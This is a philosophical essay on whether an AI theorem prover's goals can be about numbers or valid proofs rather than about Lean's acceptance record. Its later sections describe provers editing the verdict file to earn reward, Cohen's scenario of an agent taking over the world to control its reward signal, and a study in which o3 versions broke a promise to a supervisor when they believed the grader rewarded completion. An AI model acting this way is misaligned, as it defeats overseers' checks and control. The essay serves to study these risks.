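Mathematicians define "computable" in terms of numbers, so the argument might be circular. Halbach and Horsten reply that they mean the practical skill of manipulating symbols by rules, which people can have without a theory of it. But they then have to say that every number has a symbol, and a sceptic can ask whether "every number" includes nonstandard numbers with nonstandard symbols. Their final proposal avoids this by treating the numbers themselves as symbols. Any notation, such as Roman or decimal, will do if it satisfies the axioms and people can calculate with it. A goal about numbers would still be abstract on this view, since nobody has written down most numerals.

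Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, think the argument from addition is sound but useless against a sceptic. A program computes a sum if it finishes after some finite number of steps, and the meaning of "finite" is in dispute. They compare the argument with a much simpler one. People can count down from any number to zero, so every number has finitely many numbers below it, and only the standard model has that feature. Nobody would expect a sceptic to accept this, and the argument from addition presupposes just as much. An appeal to practical skill doesn't help, because people only add fairly small numbers. Saying they could add larger ones "in principle" means they could do so in some finite number of steps, which relies on "finite" again.

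Button and Smith seem right about this, although they also doubt that the sceptic has a real problem. To show that PA has many models, the sceptic uses model theory and assumes that model-theoretic terms have definite meanings. That assumption is odd for someone who doubts whether mathematical terms have definite meanings.

Horsten's later paper, *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, still holds that people single out the structure through what they assert about numbers together with their ability to compute. Carrara, Plebani and Martino reject this in *Computability, Finiteness and the Standard Model of Arithmetic* and appeal instead to an intuition of absolute finiteness. It is hard to know how anyone would check whether a network had that intuition. An advantage of Horsten's computational account is that a trained system could meet its condition much as a person does, by adding numbers.

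### Counting seconds

Hartry Field proposed that the physical world could settle what "finite" means. Consider sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member, with at least one second between any two members. Field assumes that time goes on forever, so that there is no limit to how large these sets can be, and that no such set is infinite. Then we can say:

$$\text{There are finitely many }F\text{s}\iff\text{the }F\text{s pair off with some or all members of such a set.}$$

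If words such as "event" and "second" have definite meanings, then "finite" does too. We can then exclude nonstandard numbers by adding the condition that every number has only finitely many numbers below it.

Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, objects that the assumption about time already uses the notion of finiteness. Someone with a different notion of "finite" could accept the assumption under that notion, and would then reach the conclusion under it too. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, concedes that the argument wouldn't convince anyone who already believes that "finite" is indeterminate. He meant it for people who think the word has a definite meaning but are puzzled about how it could. Field thinks that if the physical assumptions are false, we have to learn to live with the indeterminacy.

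Charles Parsons asked why we should succeed in forming physical concepts if we fail to form mathematical ones, especially since physicists used sophisticated mathematics to develop their concept of time. Field sympathized somewhat with such worries but knew of no other way to give "finite" a definite meaning. It seems strange that the meaning of "PA is consistent" should depend on whether the universe will last forever.

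If Field is right, even human arithmetic depends on physics, but a goal about numbers could still be purely abstract. Suppose someone introduces the name "Marty" for the number of moons that Mars has, which is two. The wish that Marty be prime is about the number 2, and destroying a moon wouldn't change whether it is fulfilled. In the same way, time could help to determine which structure a goal is about without being part of what the goal is about.

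The goal would be physical if "finite" meant "pairs off with some such set of events, whatever events there turn out to be". This is the *de dicto* reading again, as in "whatever this computer outputs". It is less dangerous here, because even a very capable prover is unlikely to be able to change how long time lasts.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam (1980) challenges all these proposals in *Models and Reality*. He begins with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that any first-order theory with a model has one whose members can be put in a list. Set theory proves that the real numbers can't be put in a list. Yet if set theory is consistent, it has a model in which everything, including all its "real numbers", is on one list. These results are consistent because the list is not an object in the model. But the existence of such a model shows that the axioms fail to capture what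 mathematicians mean by a set.

Unintended models remain even when Putnam adds to the axioms everything else that might pick out the intended one, including an ideal theory of all of science and the correct result of every possible measurement. If understanding a language is just using it, and all of that use fits many models, nothing seems left that could select one of them.

Putnam treats any account of what fixes the reference of our words, whether causes, computing or the passage of time, as more theory, whose words also need interpreting. In an unintended model, "cause", "compute" and "second" have unintended meanings too, and the account is also true there. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality had seemed to anchor language in reality in causal theories of reference, but Putnam's argument makes it one more relation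 open to interpretation.

Putnam also applied the argument to computing machines. Cognitive psychologists often suppose that the brain computes in an inner language, "mentalese". If understanding mentalese consists only of having a program for using it, and that program deals only with what is inside the brain, it is unclear how any term of mentalese could refer to anything outside it. The same question arises for a neural network's activations.

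David Lewis answered that a constraint on reference is a condition an interpretation has to meet, not another sentence for it to make true. If causes fix reference, they do so however anyone interprets the word "cause". This reply seems right, but it doesn't identify the constraint. Lewis suggested that some things are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that roughly fits its use. Palmira illustrates this in *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions* with the word "green". A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Both properties may fit how people have used "green" so far, but green things resemble one another more than grue things do, so the word refers to green rather than grue.

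On this view, the standard numbers are an excellent candidate for what people mean by "number". They form the beginning of every model of PA, and they are the only model in which a program can add. Naturalness doesn't depend on anything in the speaker, so it would apply equally to people and machines. (Whether training favours simple goals is a separate question.) However, Lewis took naturalness as basic and didn't define it. Palmira points out that we judge how natural physical things are by observing how similar they are, which we can't do with abstract objects. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines whether virtues such as simplicity can defeat arguments that reference is indeterminate, including one that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or Sydney. He describes the result as sharper puzzles rather than a solution.

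Putnam's argument is general, which helps when considering safety. If it works, there is also no fact about whether a paperclip maximiser's goal concerns paperclips, so abstract goals are no less determinate than physical ones. The system would behave the same way whether or not the argument works.

Putnam's own solution was verificationism, the view that to understand a mathematical sentence is to know what would count as proving it. On this view, the truth goal might become the goal that somebody proves the theorem. That is a physical event, so the goal would no longer refer only to abstract objects.

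### Is 1 a member of 3?

In 1965, eight years before *Mathematical Truth*, Benacerraf raised a different problem about what numbers are. Mathematicians can identify the numbers with sets in several ways. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann both started with the empty set as zero, but they defined the next number differently:

$$\text{Zermelo: } n+1=\{n\},\qquad \text{von Neumann: } n+1=n\cup\{n\}.$$

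Zermelo defined 3 as {{{∅}}}, whose only member is 2. Von Neumann defined it as {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, whose members are 0, 1 and 2. So 1 is a member of 3 on von Neumann's definition but not on Zermelo's. Each definition gives a sequence of sets that makes all of ordinary arithmetic true, and nothing in arithmetic favours one over the other. Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't particular sets, and that arithmetic is about the structure that all such sequences share.

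Palmira defends the view that numbers are sets by arguing that "3" refers to one particular set, although nobody can know which. The account uses David Hilbert's symbol ε. The expression ε*x* *F*(*x*) stands for one chosen object that is *F*, if there are any:

$$F(t)\to F(\varepsilon x\,F(x)).$$

A choice function selects one of the suitable sequences of sets, and "3" refers to whatever comes three places after zero in that sequence. Many choice functions would do, so Palmira uses Lewis's idea of naturalness and proposes that one is more natural than the rest. We can't tell which, because we have no access to facts about how natural abstract objects are. This is consistent, but keeping the claim that 3 is a set is a weak reason to accept an unknowable fact about choice functions.

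This indeterminacy does not affect a prover's safety or usefulness. The two sequences have the same structure, so every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in both. A prover would have the same reasons to act whether its numbers were Zermelo's or von Neumann's.

### A network that may not be adding

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. By "plus" they may have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past additions fit both meanings. Kripke asks what fact about them makes it the case that they meant addition, so that their answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5.

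For a network that engineers train to add numbers of up to ten digits, the corresponding function is

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<10^{10}\text{ and }y<10^{10}\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

There are 10²⁰ pairs of such numbers. Even if the training data included every pair, a network that computed ⊕ would make no errors.

If the network is given 10,000,000,000 + 1 and prints 10,000,000,001, then it isn't computing ⊕, but it may be computing a similar function that differs from addition at twelve digits. If it prints 5, we could say that it is adding and has made a mistake, or that it is computing ⊕ correctly. The network's dispositions to print certain outputs don't settle this, because we can call an output a mistake only if we already know which function the network is supposed to compute. Its dispositions also can't match addition for all numbers, because it can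 take only a limited amount of input. The same is true of people, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime.

Looking inside the network might help. In the method children learn at school, each digit of the sum depends on the two digits above it, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and on the carried digit *k*ᵢ:

$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+k_i)\bmod 10,\qquad k_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+k_i}{10}\right\rfloor.$$

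If the network used the same mechanism for every digit, we could reasonably say that it adds but has limited capacity. If it had ten separate mechanisms and none for an eleventh digit, "ten-digit addition" would be at least as good a description. On Lewis's view, addition is also a better interpretation than ⊕ because it is the more natural function, but only if both roughly fit what the network does.

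Button and Smith point out that the quus puzzle differs from the one about nonstandard models. Someone who means quus will sooner or later say that two large numbers add up to 5, which is false. Someone whose numbers are nonstandard but who accepts PA will get every particular sum right, so no sum can reveal that their numbers are nonstandard. They may even agree with us about every sentence of arithmetic.

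That makes quus the more serious problem for safety, because a goal can change in the same way outside the conditions of training. As before, *d* is 1 for a valid derivation and *a* is 1 if Lean's record shows an acceptance. Suppose the prover tries to make *g* large, where

$$g=\begin{cases}d & \text{if the prover can't alter Lean's record}\\ a & \text{if it can.}\end{cases}$$

If Lean is reliable and the prover never has access to its record during training, *g* always equals *d*, and nothing in the training data distinguishes this goal from the derivation goal. The difference would appear when the prover first gained access to the record, because it could then make *g* equal to 1 by writing "accepted" in the file. Engineers can test for this particular goal by giving the prover access to a copy of the record that it takes to be the real one. But each condition that never arose in training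 allows another goal of this kind, and no series of tests can cover them all.

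## Whether a model inherits reference from human text

If a network sees only sums, it remains open whether it is adding. A language model, however, learns from text by people who already use "plus" to refer to addition and "prime" to refer to prime numbers. A speaker or system inherits reference when it takes over words from others who already refer with them. If a language model can do this, as children do, it doesn't have to establish reference to numbers on its own.

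Sceptics reply that a model receives only strings of symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It could copy their use of "coconut" perfectly and still not know what the word means, because it can't connect the word with coconuts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

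### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, answer that a model's inputs are strings with a history. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail looks, by chance, like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student who has read nothing about Peano except that sentence, texts it to someone. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's false belief doesn't change whom the name refers to, just as people who think Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refer to Einstein, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

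If that history is enough for Luke, it may be enough for a model that learned from the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen make this claim only about the model's words, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. They also leave open whether models meet a further condition that may apply, which is having at least a slight, unspoken intention to use a word as others do. Children, unlike ants, have this intention, but finding out whether models do would take a lot of philosophy of mind.

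In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies that history doesn't generally settle what a word refers to. The dispute concerns Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a chemical, XYZ, that looks and behaves just like water. "Water" refers to XYZ there and to H₂O here, apparently because each liquid is part of the local word's history. But that history can't explain why our word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because everyone who has been near H₂O has also been near oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, since what they count as water depends on the experiment.

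Ostertag adds that Kripke required more than a name's history. A speaker who picks up a name from others must also intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but doubts that either is true.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, thinks that models can do without the intention. Its purpose is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People need it when they first learn a name, but afterwards they use the name automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to change it. In a language model, Koch argues, training serves the same purpose, because it makes the model use words as the texts use them. (Koch has since defended this view against Green, who prefers an account inspired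 by J. L. Austin.)

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* counters that training treats the texts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without considering what the books mean. On this view, a model's words do refer, but only through its designers' intentions, just as a thermostat's display can be true because people built it to show the temperature.

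The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, though the account is roughly right. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because a language model preserves a great deal of how philosophers use words, unlike a count of "and"s, which preserves almost nothing. If the model puts "Einstein" near "relativity", it does so because people used the name for Einstein. That gives it a causal link to him, even if no step of training treats the name as a name.

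### Whether meaning needs intentions

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model could inherit all its meaning, as a photocopy does. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare even if the machine copied it by accident. But a language model writes new sentences. A program that drew words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence would be a fluke, like a pattern the wind leaves in sand. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model's sentences are different because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

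Inheritance doesn't explain how new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited that reference from anyone. When people introduce a name, they intend it to refer to something. The user's intentions can't explain this case, because a random generator could have produced the same prompt by chance and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists can easily answer that the model has intentions of its own if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald count the case as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but allow that one could instead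 deny that "Marion Starlight" refers.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that meaning requires intentions but argue that models lack the right kind. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only the speaker's intention determines whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both cases. Readers find the output meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote it.

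The point about vectors holds only for the first step of the network's computation. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work finding that in BERT, an earlier language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense once the network has processed the context.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, based on an imaginary language called English\* that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people who spoke English\* had written the same training texts, the model would plausibly have ended up with the same weights and outputs. Its weights therefore don't depend on what the texts mean. Those who think history determines reference can accept this, since people on Twin Earth could have brains identical to ours except for the water in them and still mean something else by "water". But then reference depends on something that doesn't affect what the model does.

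### Structure inside the model

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) sorts the debate into five positions. The last column of the table applies them to "prime number", a term Søgaard doesn't discuss.

| Position | What gives a model's words reference | What follows for "prime number" |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Nothing | The phrase has no meaning in the model's output |
| Inference only | Nothing, though words have meaning through their relations to other words | The phrase has a meaning but doesn't refer |
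| Structure | A match between the model's internal map and what the words are about | It refers if the model's map has the structure of the numbers |
| History | The chains of human use behind the training text | It refers if people's phrase does |
| Feedback | Conversation with people in later training | It can refer only in chatbots |

The evidence for structure comes from matching one model's internal map to another's. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the maps of two languages, without using any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the maps recorded only how words relate to other words. He calls the result "weak" reference because it connects words with other representations of the world rather than with the world itself.

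Søgaard objects to the feedback view by imagining a model so good at conversation that further training changes none of its parameters. On that view, the model's words would refer after the training, but those of an identical copy from before it would not. That does seem absurd, but the same objection applies to any view on which history matters, including his own. His objection to relying on history alone is more convincing. Suppose two models learn to complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door", one by associating doors with slamming and the other by associating them with Benny. Both have the same connection to the text, but the first seems to understand it better. Søgaard concludes that history and internal structure both contribute, with history mattering more for proper names and structure more for colours.

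### From Peano to prime numbers

Most of this debate concerns people and substances, which, unlike numbers, have effects. These authors mention numbers only in passing, so the following steps extend their arguments beyond what they claim.

The chain of uses behind "prime number" ends at the people who first defined the phrase, unlike the chain behind "Peano", which leads back to Peano himself. So the chain behind "prime number" can pass on whatever reference people already have, but it can't create any. If people refer to primes, and if models can inherit reference, then a model's phrase refers to primes too. Whether people refer to primes is an old problem, and training data can't help with it.

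Koch's argument doesn't cover "prime number" as it stands. It covers names and "paradigm terms", which people explain through samples, as when they say that water is the same liquid as the stuff in this glass. Nobody has a sample of a prime, and which numbers are prime doesn't depend on what the actual world contains. But Koch follows Kripke in allowing people to fix a name's reference by description, and nothing in his account of how words are passed on requires a sample. A prime can be described as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A model that learned from a textbook has this definition as well as the phrase, whereas no text contains Peano himself.

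Ostertag's problem is worse for numbers. H₂O is at least part of the history of the word "water", but the history of "prime number" involves neither the primes nor any rival candidate. One rival is the collection of primes below some bound too large for anyone ever to write down. Causes can't determine whether "prime number" refers to the primes or to this collection. Mathematical practice can, because people since Euclid have proved that there is no largest prime, and the rival collection has a largest member.

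This makes use more important than history, which helps language models because text contains a detailed record of how words are used. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a view, due to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. One example is "prime number", which people don't ground directly in perception either. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) makes a similar point about axioms, whose meaning for most people lies in their role in a formal system. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes "referential" grounding from "relational" grounding, which comes from a word's relations to other words. People have seen coconuts and the octopus hasn't, but neither has seen a prime number, so relational grounding may be most of what anyone has for that concept.

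Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that a pattern of relations isn't enough for meaning. Logicians define "and" by rules that let us infer "A and B" from A and B together, and infer either one from "A and B". An AND-gate, a component that switches on only when both its inputs are on, has the same pattern but doesn't mean anything. The rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already stand for propositions. One could raise the same objection about arithmetic, since many things can have the structure of the numbers. But the objection is weaker there, because if Benacerraf is right, arithmetic is only about that structure.

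### A prover that has never read anything

Unlike the language model, a prover could start from random parameters and learn a formal game. It would receive rows of arbitrary marks, change them by permitted moves, and get a reward when it reached a target row. Its designers would know that the marks encode arithmetic, but it would never have processed a sentence about numbers. Kimina-Prover isn't like this, since it started from a language model. This comparison is again an extension of the debate.

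This prover has no human words from which to inherit reference. We may be able to interpret its output from its designers' intentions, as we can with the thermostat, but those intentions don't determine what the prover responds to. A thermostat's display is about the temperature of the room even if its sensor mostly responds to a draught from the window.

However, the prover handles actual derivations. If people can name types of sentences through their instances, as Roland holds, the prover may refer to types of derivation in the same way. It could refer to numbers only through the marks' role in its reasoning, so the comparison with the AND-gate is stronger for numbers. The derivation goal therefore looks easier for the prover to have than the truth goal. A language model has a better chance of referring to both derivations and numbers, but it also inherits words for computers, passwords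 and the people who might switch it off. This is a serious drawback for a designer who wants a system that cares only about mathematics.

### What mathematicians accept and what is proved

Even if a model's words refer correctly, predicting text may not teach it to recognise the things they refer to. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains this with trees. People have some method for judging whether a thing is a tree, and a good fake can fool them. Learning that method, including its mistakes, helps a model predict what people write. Learning which things are actually trees helps much less, since what people write depends on what they took to be trees. Asking the model in plain English for an *actual* tree helps only if it has that concept and connects the words with it.

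The argument, applied to mathematics, separates what mathematicians accept from what is proved. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. A model trained on everything written before 1885 should predict that the next textbook will call the theorem proved, even if the model has detected the mistake.

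More exactly, let *D* be whether a proof is valid, *J* whether mathematicians judge it to be valid, and *T* the text they write about it. If *T* depends on *D* only through *J*, then

$$P(T\mid J,D)=P(T\mid J),$$

so a model that already knows *J* predicts no better by also knowing *D*. Suppose that ten of a thousand accepted proofs contain mistakes, and that people will find four of them. A model that predicts people perfectly will expect four corrections. One that goes by validity will expect ten, and training will penalise it for the other six.

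The gap is probably narrower for proofs than for trees. The essay's author is most hopeful about cases where the real concept is also useful in the model's own picture of the world, and validity often is. Checking each step of a proof is a good way to predict whether a careful referee will object and an even better way to predict Lean's output, so training on text that includes Lean files and their error messages rewards a model for working out what is valid. But the model is still predicting what Lean prints, including any errors caused by bugs in Lean. A model may therefore track validity closely in short formal proofs, but something more like acceptance in long informal ones.

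The phrase "valid proof" can still refer to valid proofs. In another of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell elms from beeches still mean beeches by "beech", and they are wrong if they call an elm a beech. Similarly, a model could mean valid proofs by "valid proof" even if it applies the phrase to whatever mathematicians would accept.

### The gap between words and goals

A mechanic on commission can talk accurately about what a car needs while aiming to sell as many parts as possible. Likewise, a model might say "valid proof", refer to valid proofs and explain well what makes them valid, while something else steers its behaviour, such as an internal state that responds to Lean printing "accepted". Two arguments from the debate about words are relevant to this possibility, though it isn't part of that debate.

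Suppose two models have the same weights, but "valid proof" refers to valid proofs in the one trained on English and to something else in the one trained on English\*, only because of the history of their training text. The models would still act alike in the same situation. If both could edit the file that holds Lean's verdict, either both would do it or neither would. So inherited reference can't make a system safe if it makes no difference to the weights.

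The other argument comes from "Marion Starlight". A word inherits its reference from people who used it before. No person has used the internal state that steers a model, so that state can't inherit reference directly. It may still get its content from its role in the model's behaviour, or from a connection to a word that does refer.

Designers could try to create such a connection by giving the model a written goal, "find a valid proof", as the program did for the simulated character who planned a party. What the model looks for then depends on how it applies the phrase. If it goes by what mathematicians would accept, a sufficiently persuasive fallacy will count as a valid proof. A commenter on *Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggested that live feedback from people would teach a model to connect human concepts with the real things. The author replied that those people can still be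 fooled, for instance by a papier-mâché tree. Another commenter thought that human concepts, even with their flaws, might be good enough for an honest AI that helps to build its successor. The author found that plausible, but was more worried about systems far more capable than people.

The written goal also has to be what steers the model. When engineers then reward the model for proofs that pass Lean's check, they strengthen whatever produces those proofs, whether or not it involves the meaning of "valid proof".

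## What reward can and cannot single out

Engineers who reward a prover for passing Lean's check hope to strengthen the derivation goal, but the rewards fit the printout goal just as well. For this comparison, the derivation goal has to be that the prover's own output is a valid derivation, since a failed attempt at a provable theorem earns nothing. The argument has five steps:

1. Reward reaches a prover only through a physical process, such as Lean running on a computer and a training program reading its verdict.
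2. If Lean is reliable and nobody tampers with the verdict, Lean accepts an attempt exactly when the attempt is a valid derivation.
3. So "reward comes when the attempt is valid" and "reward comes when Lean accepts" fit every training example equally well.
4. Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well doesn't favour either.
5. So if training gives the prover one of these goals and not the other, something besides the rewards must explain it.

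A better checker doesn't help. The only examples that separate the two goals are Lean's mistakes, and those reward the printout.

### Cats and derivations

The same argument applies to ordinary objects. Suppose people train a system to spot cats through a camera and reward it when its answer matches a labeller's. If the labeller never errs, "there is a cat" and "the labeller will say cat" fit the rewards equally well. Yet few people would conclude from this that no system can learn about cats.

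Reward can single out a cat more easily than a number, because the cat reflects light into the camera and so causes part of the signal. Engineers can also replace the cat with a photograph to see which one the system responds to, but they can't remove a text's validity without changing the text. Still, the text is physical, and its form causes Lean's verdict much as the cat's shape causes the picture, so reward can single out derivations almost as well as cats. The truth goal is harder to single out, because the numbers themselves play no part in producing any verdict.

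Mathematics also has the advantage that a prover can check a derivation within its own computation, whereas a system can't work out by thinking whether a cat is in front of the camera. The prover probably has to do something like this checking anyway to write proofs that pass.

It may even be a mistake to ask which of the two facts a reward is about. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as syntax, like the words of a language. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they express, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On this view, rewarding valid derivations and rewarding acceptances mean the same thing as long as they rank the prover's available policies in the same order. Their meanings differ only once some available policy can edit Lean's record.

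Simple rewards can't express some preferences. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that for every finite environment, there is a way to divide policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest state can express. For example, suppose a proof has two steps, each in notation A or B, and engineers want the prover to keep to one notation. The rewards for the steps add up, so AA and BB together earn as much as AB and BA together. The two consistent proofs therefore can't both earn more than either inconsistent one. A reward for the whole proof, such as one based on Lean's final check, avoids this particular problem.

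### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined the ambiguity of reward in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains its main example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and an AI agent receives the result as its reward.

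The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera records. To find out which is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent does best by controlling what the camera records and stopping people from interfering. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take over the world to make sure it could do both.

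For the prover, the number on the box corresponds to whether its output is valid, and the camera corresponds to the file that records Lean's result. Writing "accepted" in that file corresponds to holding up the paper.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do, and it has to value information. It must not find the distal model vastly more plausible from the start, and experiments have to be cheap. Let *p* be the probability it gives the proximal model, *G* what it would gain by learning that this model is true, and *c* the cost of the test. A rational agent runs the test if

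$$pG>c.$$

An agent that thinks the proximal model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true will still test it if the possible gain is more than a thousand times the reward it gives up by testing. An agent that plans over many years could expect a gain that large, but one that cares only about its next five rewards probably couldn't.

Cohen thinks the argument fails for a chess program. The model "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one in which a computer on Earth simulates a board and decides who has won, and it is hard to see how a program could test the difference by moving pawns. A prover trained only on formulas is in much the same position. A general model is more like the agent with the camera. It has to understand computers for other tasks, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

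### Turner's reply

Cohen's agent treats reward as evidence about what it should maximise. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), denies that training by reward has to produce agents like that. In a simple form of policy-gradient training, the prover receives a statement *x* and writes an attempt *y*. The training program then changes the prover's parameters θ as follows:

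$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here *r* is the reward, η is a small step size, and the gradient is the direction of change that makes *y* more likely. The reward only scales the change. The prover doesn't receive *r* as an input, and nothing in the formula makes *r* the prover's goal. Training strengthens whatever computation led to *y*, whether that was a desire for acceptance, an interest in derivations or a habit of trying induction first.

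Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The prover would be a reward optimiser if it preferred a false "accepted" to a valid proof that Lean rejected. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a learned model of the environment.

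*Two notions of a goal* helps explain the disagreement by separating target states, which a system acts to bring about, from success metrics, which shape the system through feedback. Once training ends, a system still acts to bring about target states, but feedback no longer shapes it. People keep learning from feedback while they act. Cohen has in mind agents that also keep learning what earns reward.

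Cohen replies to Turner that a general agent must sometimes work out its goal as it goes. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, can do well only if it uses the score to discover what each game requires. This argument is weaker for a prover, which receives a precise statement of each task. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern goes further than Cohen and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. That post asks for proofs or experiments on the question.

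Turner originally argued that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen a desire for it. But language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped this argument, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser.

### Testing for an interest in the grader

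A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output, as Lean does for the prover. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed models' beliefs about graders to test whether the models act on those beliefs. Two copies of a model were each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users who prefer loops. The other set swapped the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader and not the users.

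The documents have to put the grader and the users in conflict. Otherwise, a model whose only goal is to please users might infer that they share the grader's taste. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the method could identify it. It mostly did, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four evaluations.

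They then tested four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewards completing the task, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, but only by about 2 in the early one.

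This is good evidence that reward can make a model's behaviour depend on what its grader rewards. It doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because a model that wants approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, would behave the same way. The effect also varies between models. Training models to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

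Researchers could adapt this method to proofs without installing a faulty version of Lean. They would train one copy of a prover on documents saying that its grader accepts a certain invalid inference, and another copy on documents saying that the grader rejects it. Both sets of documents would explain why the inference is invalid. If only the first copy used the inference, that would be evidence for the printout goal.

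Reading the goal from the network's parameters would be more direct, but this can fail even in a very simple case. In an experiment from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), up to 1,000 small linear networks each learned one of two tasks, and classifiers couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The paper attributes this to the many different ways in which weights can realise the same goal. Raw weights are a crude measure, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether activations in larger networks reveal goals.

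Engineers could also drop reward and have the system infer its goal from what people do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) warns that common methods of this kind give high reward to situations that people value only for what they lead to. Mathematicians who use Lean revise their files until Lean accepts them, so a system could easily infer that their goal is acceptance. Cohen describes a stranger possibility, in which the system concludes that people act in order to have human-like actions entered on its machine.

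### Flies and small dark things

Even if researchers found a state inside the prover that steers it towards good proofs, they would still need a theory of what that state is about. Philosophers of mind have tried to derive what a state is about from physical facts, mainly from what it correlates with or why it exists.

Covariation theories hold that a state is about whatever it reliably accompanies. Fred Dretske gave an exact version in terms of information. A signal *s* carries the information that *F*, for someone with background knowledge *k*, if

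$$P(F\mid s,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(F\mid k)<1.$$

If *F* is a necessary truth, such as "there are infinitely many primes", its probability is 1 with or without the signal, so the second condition fails and no signal carries the information that *F*. If we drop that condition, every signal carries this information for every necessary truth. Either way, the theory can't explain how a state of the prover could be about the truth of one theorem and not another.

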